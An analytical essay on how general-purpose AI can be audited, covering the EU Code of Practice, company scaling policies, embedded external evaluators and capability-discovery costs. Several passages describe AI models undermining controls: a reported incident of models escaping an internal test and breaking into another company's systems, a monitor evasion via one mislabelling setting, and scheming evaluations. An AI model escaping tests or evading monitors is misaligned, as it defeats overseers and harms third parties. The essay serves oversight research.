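Test teams should also get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version, and, where appropriate, access to its internal activations and reasoning. The appendix gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests. It also calls for engineers who can fix software bugs and refusals that lower scores. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless they search for qualified ones and find none, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed.

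That second exemption could let an unusual skill go undetected. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-related ability, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. Two models can have the same benchmark scores and still differ in a skill that the benchmarks don't measure.

### How large a safety margin should be

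Under Measure 4.1, signatories set "tiers" for each identified risk, based on what a model can do. They must leave a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. The Code doesn't fix the size of the margin, but signatories must describe and justify it.

Suppose a developer sets a tier at hacking tasks that take an expert 20 hours, and its model can do tasks of up to 8 hours. The developer estimates that better elicitation would multiply this by 1.5, and that new tools over the next six months would double it. Together these give 8 × 1.5 × 2 = 24 hours, so the developer should treat the model as if it had already reached the tier. If the developer allowed only for the new tools, the result would be 16 hours, which is below the tier.

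Those factors are invented, and real ones can be larger. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget alone increased the best models' time horizon about sevenfold. A developer that had tested only at the lower budget and allowed for a threefold gain would have underestimated the time horizon by a wide margin.

Signatories must update their assessment when its conclusion no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained tools or computing power, or because better testing methods have appeared. That should cover cases like GPT-4 Turbo's, in which a new scaffold revealed far more skill even though the weights hadn't changed. For its most capable models, a developer must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is due in less than a month. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires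 an update, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version.

### Named dangers and unlisted skills

Every signatory to the Code must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other risks, starting from broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights. They must take into account reports of incidents and what they learn from monitoring models after release.

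Suppose a model can work out exactly where an ordinary photograph was taken. None of the four named risks obviously covers this ability. A developer might put it on the longer list as a threat to privacy, but only if someone thought of it and the effect was large enough, and specific enough to advanced models, to count as "systemic". Otherwise no tier or safety margin would apply. Open-ended testing for hacking skills might reveal the ability by luck.

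| Requirement in the Code | Whether it covers a skill nobody has listed |
|---|---|
| Listing risks beyond the four named ones | Yes, if someone imagines the harm or reports an incident |
| Open-ended testing | Partly, because the testing starts from an identified risk |
| Strong elicitation | Only once there is a test for the skill |
| Tiers and safety margins | No |
| Monitoring after release | Often, because users may find the skill first |

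Monitoring is probably the best of these for finding an unexpected skill, but it happens after the public already has the model. The suggested methods include watching public forums, paying people who report flaws and supporting outside research. Signatories also have to give some independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including to a version with few safeguards. They normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

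US state laws do more to set schedules for reports and audits than to require searches for unknown capabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that California requires large developers to send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Illinois requires a yearly independent audit of whether a developer has complied with the state's law. A developer could pass this audit without the auditor looking for any capability the developer hadn't listed.

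### What the companies promise

Companies' own policies also focus mainly on specific dangers. OpenAI tracks capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and Anthropic has set thresholds for skills such as making chemical and biological weapons or speeding up AI research.

Anthropic's experience shows why a fixed timetable is hard to keep. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) originally called for tests every three months. In an October 2024 review, the company admitted finishing its latest round three days late because its teams wanted to improve their elicitation. It extended the interval to six months so testers wouldn't have to rush. The longer interval improves each test but leaves more time for a skill to appear between tests.

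The same review found that some tests had left out basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting or choosing the best of several answers. Kojima and colleagues had measured how much step-by-step prompting could improve performance more than two years earlier. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and said it had begun to track such gaps.

The old policy also included a safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. Tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer, and Anthropic conceded that its techniques couldn't confidently predict one. Research hasn't clearly solved this problem. For example, the fine-tuning forecasts by Snell and colleagues fell short of a sixfold lead.

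In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the entire policy with one built around published safety goals and Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. Version 3.3, from May, refined the rules for updating the assessment of a single model between reports. This approach relies more on judgement than fixed thresholds do, but applying the thresholds had also come to require judgement. When Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, it said that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

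The three leading developers also give themselves discretion over outside testing. In the passages that Charnock and colleagues quote, Anthropic promises tests by external parties "as appropriate", OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind includes external evaluations "as appropriate". The EU Code is stricter because a signatory that doesn't use outside evaluators must show that one of the two exemptions applies.

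Companies' actual use of helpful-only models is easier to compare than their promises about them. Anthropic used one for some of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss not to refuse before measuring its worst-case capabilities. Both companies ran these tests themselves, and outside auditors usually get less access.

### The case for access during development

Most outside auditors have tested nearly finished models through an online interface. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that this is too late. It points out that some severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and that others depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. The post cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's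 models escaped an internal test and broke into another company's systems.

*We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), an earlier post by Apollo Research, describes three kinds of access that would let outsiders study the training itself.

One way to audit a model during training is to test intermediate checkpoints. The auditor can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or can query the checkpoints directly and follow up on anything odd. Direct access is much better for finding a skill that nobody has listed, since a fixed set covers only what the auditor thought of beforehand.

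The second is to inspect the training data, including the RL environments and the model's attempts in them. An auditor could then see what the model had practised and which rewards gave partial credit, both of which affect whether RL might have built a new skill. To limit how much it reveals, a developer could start by sharing only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, or data from an old training run.

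The third is to review the developer's decisions. Apollo Research worries that a developer that sees alarming reasoning may add training examples with nicer reasoning, and do so again each time the problem returns. Each change might be sensible, but together they could remove the evidence of the problem without fixing it. A capability auditor could also use a log of such changes to decide when to repeat a test.

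Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training than in the final model. Apollo also plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the outcome. The evidence on capabilities is more direct. A small Pythia model partly lost a skill late in training, and RL reduced the number of problems that a Qwen model could solve in 256 attempts. In both cases, testing only the final model would have understated what an earlier version could do.

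### Costs and objections

Auditing during training could delay a model's release less than testing the finished model, because auditors can study checkpoints as training continues. But somebody has to pay for the extra tests, and few organisations can do them well. Charnock and colleagues, who support giving auditors the same access as employees, accept that evaluators might have to take staff away from pre-release testing.

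Developers worry most that audits will leak their secrets. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from ideas that fit into a few sentences. A developer can protect bulk information by keeping the audit on its own computers and limiting how much data leaves them. But once an auditor has learned a key idea, only a contract can stop it from spreading. One remedy is a waiting period before auditors can join a competitor, like the year that some senior US bank examiners must wait before working for a bank they supervised.

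Remote access also creates a security risk, because someone could steal the auditor's login details and use them to reach the model. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer auditors to work in the developer's offices, on its equipment. The first such assessment took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could cause the system to mislabel an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. An outsider with only an online interface would have been unlikely to find this.

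Auditors also need to keep their held-out test questions private, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. If a developer saw the questions and trained on them, later scores would mean little. The EU Code addresses part of this problem by barring signatories from storing or analysing an external evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's permission.

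Legal risk may discourage developers that would otherwise cooperate. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an AI audit. While audits remain voluntary, a developer can avoid this risk by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues mention clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication, but withdrawals would distort the public record. If three audits out of ten found serious problems and those three developers withdrew, the public would see only the seven good results.

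Auditors find it harder to stay independent when the developer chooses them, controls their access and may pay them. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for evaluators that have no other significant business with the company and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. It also calls for several evaluator organisations to work at each company, with protection from retaliation and the same access as senior staff who do similar work.

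### OpenAI's first agreements

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside organisations Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI gives the partners access to "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs.

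METR's part comes closest to what a capability auditor would want. METR will study OpenAI's largest RL run so far, with access to relevant checkpoints and records of the model's attempts. It will set its own priorities and run its own elicitation experiments. But it is studying misaligned behaviour, so it may have little reason to look for a harmless-looking skill that could matter later.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unflattering. Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless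 OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a definite conclusion. But Apollo has kept the right to explain publicly what it couldn't examine and how redactions affect its findings. If it reports that it found nothing, readers will be able to judge how much of the training it could search.

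## Whether general-purpose skill is harder to oversee

Most of the rules and access agreements so far deal with dangers that somebody has already named. This makes it tempting to conclude that general-purpose skill is harder to oversee than skill trained for a set task, where oversight includes audits, rules and the monitoring of use. But "harder" could mean three different things:

- Oversight of general skill costs more for the same level of confidence.
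- It covers less, because on any realistic budget a larger share of the important skills goes untested.
- It is impossible in principle, whatever the budget or method.

An argument that supports one of these may not support the others. Whether general-purpose skill is harder to oversee also depends on what it is compared with. Auditing a large language model costs more than auditing one program that ranks job applications, but the model may replace hundreds of such programs, each of which would have needed its own audit.

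### No specification to test against

Safety engineers usually start from what a product is for. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they take a part's intended behaviour, such as a pump moving 50 litres a minute, and apply guide words like "no", "more" and "less". This gives them failures to examine: no flow, too much flow and too little flow. A general-purpose language model has no single intended behaviour to start from.

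*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) traces this difficulty through the whole process of managing risk. Most existing AI risk standards were written for narrow systems and start from the intended use. Some regulators sort AI systems by sector or level of risk, but a general model belongs in several categories at once. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because a customer who fine-tunes a model becomes partly its developer.

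When a model has no set purpose, it is also hard to say how much risk is acceptable. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Leading AI developers mostly set thresholds for capabilities instead. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a capability is only a stand-in for risk, since the harm also depends on who uses the model and what defences they meet.

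An auditor of a general model therefore has to draw up the list of uses that a specification would have supplied. The missing specification supports the claims about both cost and coverage, because drawing up the list costs money and the list will be incomplete. It doesn't show that oversight is impossible. There is a true answer to whether a model can find flaws in a web browser, even if nobody intended the model to do it. The auditor needs a specification only to judge whether the answer is acceptable and when to stop looking.

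No specification has ever listed everything people might do with a product. Safety standards already ask manufacturers to consider misuse they can reasonably foresee, but anticipating uses is a much larger problem with a general model.

### What a general score measures

An auditor without a list of uses might measure general ability instead. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that treating a few influential benchmarks as broad measures of progress has problems of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what people take it to measure.

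A test's validity is easier to check when the model has a defined use. If a company wants a model to sort insurance claims, it can compare the test score with the model's later record on real claims. For general ability, there is no single later record to compare with.

This is a strong objection to treating a high average score as proof of broad competence, or a low one as proof of safety. It is weaker against forecasts that auditors can check, such as those Zhou and colleagues made from ability scales. Those forecasts were moderately accurate on new benchmarks, which is limited evidence of validity.

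The objection by Raji and colleagues hardly applies to a direct demonstration. When Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Mythos Preview, they moved from benchmarks to real software, partly because the model might have remembered published flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. The researchers mostly looked for memory errors, which a standard tool could confirm were real. Interpreting such a result requires no theory of general ability. But the result covers only one skill, so the objection is mainly a reason to doubt how much an audit has covered.

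### Combinations of skills

A model that can read old handwriting and translate Dutch may be able to turn seventeenth-century Dutch letters into English, but neither a handwriting test nor a translation test would show whether it can. The number of such combinations grows quickly with the number of skills. A model with 100 skills has 4,950 possible pairs of skills and 161,700 possible triples.

The table shows the cost of testing each combination once, at two prices from earlier sections. The lower price is what Automated Capability Discovery spent on each machine-written task family it kept. The higher is the cost of a long run on AISI's simulated network with Claude Opus 4.5.

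| Skills combined | Combinations | Cost at $0.34 each | Cost at $85 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | $1,700 | $421,000 |
| 3 | 161,700 | $55,000 | $13.7 million |
| 4 | 3.9 million | $1.3 million | $333 million |
| 5 | 75 million | $26 million | $6.4 billion |

A large developer could afford to test every group of four quickly, but not thoroughly. The need to test combinations therefore makes oversight more expensive and reduces how much a fixed budget can cover.

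Auditors could skip most of these tests if they could predict a combined skill from its parts. Sometimes they can, but Liu and colleagues found that the models they tested learned some combined tasks before the parts, and Sun and colleagues found that a model they trained on single complications learned to handle pairs of them.

Random sampling can show that dangerous triples are uncommon, but not that there are none. If an auditor tests 300 of the 161,700 triples and finds nothing dangerous, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the triples are dangerous. But 1% is still about 1,600 triples. If only one triple were dangerous, the auditor would have to test about 153,600 of them for a 95% chance of including it.

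*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls it "nearly impossible" to test exhaustively everything a general model might do well. The same is true of very simple software. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, too many to test. Programmers trust it because they can work out from the code what it will do with the inputs they haven't tested. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, so its auditors have to hope that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. This difference seems more important than the number of possible cases, and better tools for understanding models could reduce it.

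In 1953, Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This does not rule out auditing a general-purpose model, because an auditor needs an answer about only one program. The theorem also applies to programs with a narrow purpose, so it does not show that general-purpose skill is harder to oversee. A fixed model accepts a limited amount of text, so all its possible inputs could in principle be tested. In practice there are too many, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

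The claim of impossibility is more plausible when the system isn't fixed, either because people keep inventing tools for it or because it is open-ended in the sense Hughes and colleagues define. Even then, an auditor can still give a guarantee with a date and conditions attached, though not a permanent one.

### Uses that nobody foresaw

Anderljung and colleagues use the term "unexpected capabilities problem" to mean that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and unnoticed, during development or after release. This is broader than a customer finding a new use for a known skill, because the skill itself may be new.

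They use the problem to argue that rules for particular sectors are not enough. A government can regulate how hospitals and power companies use AI because it knows who they are. But if a general model has an undetected dangerous skill, anyone with access might use it, including criminals who ignore such rules. They therefore want oversight to begin during development and continue after release. Safeguards are also harder to design, because they may have to stop misuse of skills the developer hasn't identified.

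Audits before release probably cover less than people assume, because users make far more attempts than auditors do. Suppose a skill appears in one request out of a million. An auditor who makes 100,000 varied requests has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If a million users then make 20 requests each, it will appear about 20 times.

Relying on those users is also a cheap way to search for skills, but a user who discovers a dangerous one may keep quiet about it, and a discovery can take a long time. Anderljung and colleagues mention that, years after GPT-3's release, a user found a string of letters that made it malfunction.

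Narrow systems can surprise their developers too. In 2022, researchers showed that a system for discovering drugs could be used to find toxic molecules. An auditor could not have identified this harm from the system's stated purpose, so a specification alone can't make a system easy to oversee.

Still, the new use was close to the old one. The standard HAZOP guide words include "reverse", and applying it to "find safe molecules" leads to the misuse in one step. An auditor who considered uses close to the system's purpose would have had a good chance of thinking of it, and no reason to test whether the system could break into computers. A general model has a much larger range of uses close to its purpose.

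Anderljung and colleagues leave narrow models out of their proposals, even dangerous ones. They reason that the harm from a model built to find toxic compounds is intended or at least foreseen, so more targeted laws can deal with it and the developer is easier to hold liable. This reasoning applies less well to a medical model that someone other than its developer repurposed to find toxic compounds.

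### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's account of the model's hacking skills agrees with the press reports. Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train these skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements made the model much better at both fixing and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announces a programme giving selected organisations access to the model for defensive work, also attributes the model's cyber capabilities to its coding and reasoning skills.

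Anthropic has described later models in similar but more cautious terms. It writes that it did not optimise Claude Sonnet 5 for cybersecurity and that any such skill "likely emerges from its general capabilities". Its July 2026 account of Claude Opus 5 is much the same.

Mythos Preview's general ability was a warning, although not a specific one. Anthropic reports that early signs in training pointed to very strong general capabilities, and that it was concerned enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review before making the model widely available to its own staff on 24 February. Testing then revealed the jump in hacking skill. A month before the public announcement in April, the company had written that its previous model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

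The search was fairly cheap. The researchers put the model in an isolated container with a program's source code and essentially asked it to find a security flaw. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and uncovered a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be, so the total is a better guide to the cost of a search.

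This is a clear counterexample to the claim that nobody can oversee general skill. Before general release, Anthropic found an important skill that it says it had not explicitly trained. But the circumstances were favourable. Security was already on Anthropic's list of risks, its staff knew the field well, and software could confirm many of the results. Skill at predicting which employees are about to resign would probably have had no existing test, and checking the predictions would have taken months.

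The case also shows that general models get harder to test as they improve. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Mythos Preview solved every challenge it was given on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure progress. Nearly all of Anthropic's other cyber tests had the same problem. A general model can outgrow its tests in many fields at once, leaving the auditor with many sets to replace instead of the one set a narrow system would require.

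### How far shared abilities help

If most skills depend on a few shared abilities, an auditor could test a sample of skills and infer the rest. The forecasts by Zhou and colleagues partly supported this idea. Anthropic's July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5 are a harder test of it, because Opus 5 was comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on many general evaluations, and sometimes ahead. In Anthropic's hacking figures, Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on some measures but not on others.

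| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model caused at least a memory-safety crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Targets of which it took complete control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Success rate in multi-stage attack scenarios | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them, so two models can be similar at one skill and far apart at a closely related one. An auditor who assumed from their general scores that they were equally good at writing Firefox exploits would have overestimated Opus 5 by 90 exploits. That is a safer mistake than underestimating Mythos 5 by 90, which the auditor would have done with the same assumption after testing only Opus 5.

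AISI's tests suggest the opposite. In findings that Anthropic reproduces, AISI judged an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly defended networks. Opus 5 was also well ahead of Opus 4.8 on every row of the table. General ability therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to roughly where a model stands, but it is a poor guide to any one skill. Sampling can reduce the work of a broad assessment, but it doesn't close the gap in coverage when a single skill matters.

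The more hacking depends on general coding ability, the better an auditor can predict it from coding tests, but the harder it is for a developer to remove it without also weakening the model's coding. Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7, but its announcement doesn't report how well this worked.

### One audit for many products

A general model can be cheaper to oversee than a set of narrow systems if people build enough products on it. Suppose, with invented prices, that a thorough audit of the general model costs $3 million and each product built on it needs a further $20,000 check, while auditing a separate narrow system for each product would cost $40,000. The general model is then cheaper to oversee once people have built more than 150 products on it.

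| Number of products | One general model, plus checks | Separate narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $4 million | $2 million |
| 150 | $6 million | $6 million |
| 500 | $13 million | $20 million |

General skill may therefore be harder to oversee per model but easier per use. The reduction in work per use depends on how much of the model audit still applies to the products. If a customer fine-tunes the model or gives it powerful new tools, the product may need a check nearly as thorough as a new audit. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often assess a model early in its life, while many harms appear only after companies have integrated it into applications. If the shared audit misses a skill, the omission affects all 500 products.

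Monitoring can be shared in the same way if the model stays on the developer's servers. Anthropic screens all traffic to Opus 5 with a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activations. It passes anything suspicious to a second model to help decide whether to block it. The company lets users look for flaws in source code but blocks the same work on compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source.

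A developer can block some uses of a skill without removing the skill itself. But it has to know about the skill before it can decide which uses to block.

### Many bounded services

Another way to deal with general skill is to put less of it into any one system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that AI could become extremely capable without any single general agent. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each complete a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents and another design circuits. Some would develop new services, so the collection could take on almost any task.

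This would give auditors much of what they lack. Each service would have a purpose to test against, and people could inspect what passed between services. Auditors could also look for records of services connected in unusual ways, whereas a general model can combine skills within a single answer.

But services combine too, and 100 services make as many pairs as 100 skills, which is 4,950. According to Ziosi and colleagues, there is no standard way to list how the parts of a composite AI system depend on each other or who is responsible where they meet. The service that develops other services would be especially hard to audit, because what it could build is as open-ended as what a general model could be used for.

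A system built for a narrow task may still have broad skills. Drexler accepted that a service such as translation might need broad knowledge of the world. Someone who obtained that service's weights could try to draw out other skills, as people already do with general models.

The main reply to Drexler is that general agents are more useful, so companies will build them anyway. Gwern had made a version of this argument in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve or carry out each step, and it can choose which information to gather and which calculations to run. A company that insists on separate tools will therefore tend to lose to one that doesn't. Drexler answered that people could get the same flexibility by combining services, without giving any one system broad goals.

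The leading developers have so far mostly built general models. This supports the reply as a prediction, but it doesn't show that general models are safer, easier to audit, or the best choice for every job. A company that only needs to sort invoices may do better with a small system that can do little else.

Developers often limit how a general model can be used instead of building a narrow one. For example, Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview under terms that allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. The contract and monitoring restricted how partners used the model, but it kept all its other skills. An auditor has to test both whether those limits would hold and what the model could do without them.
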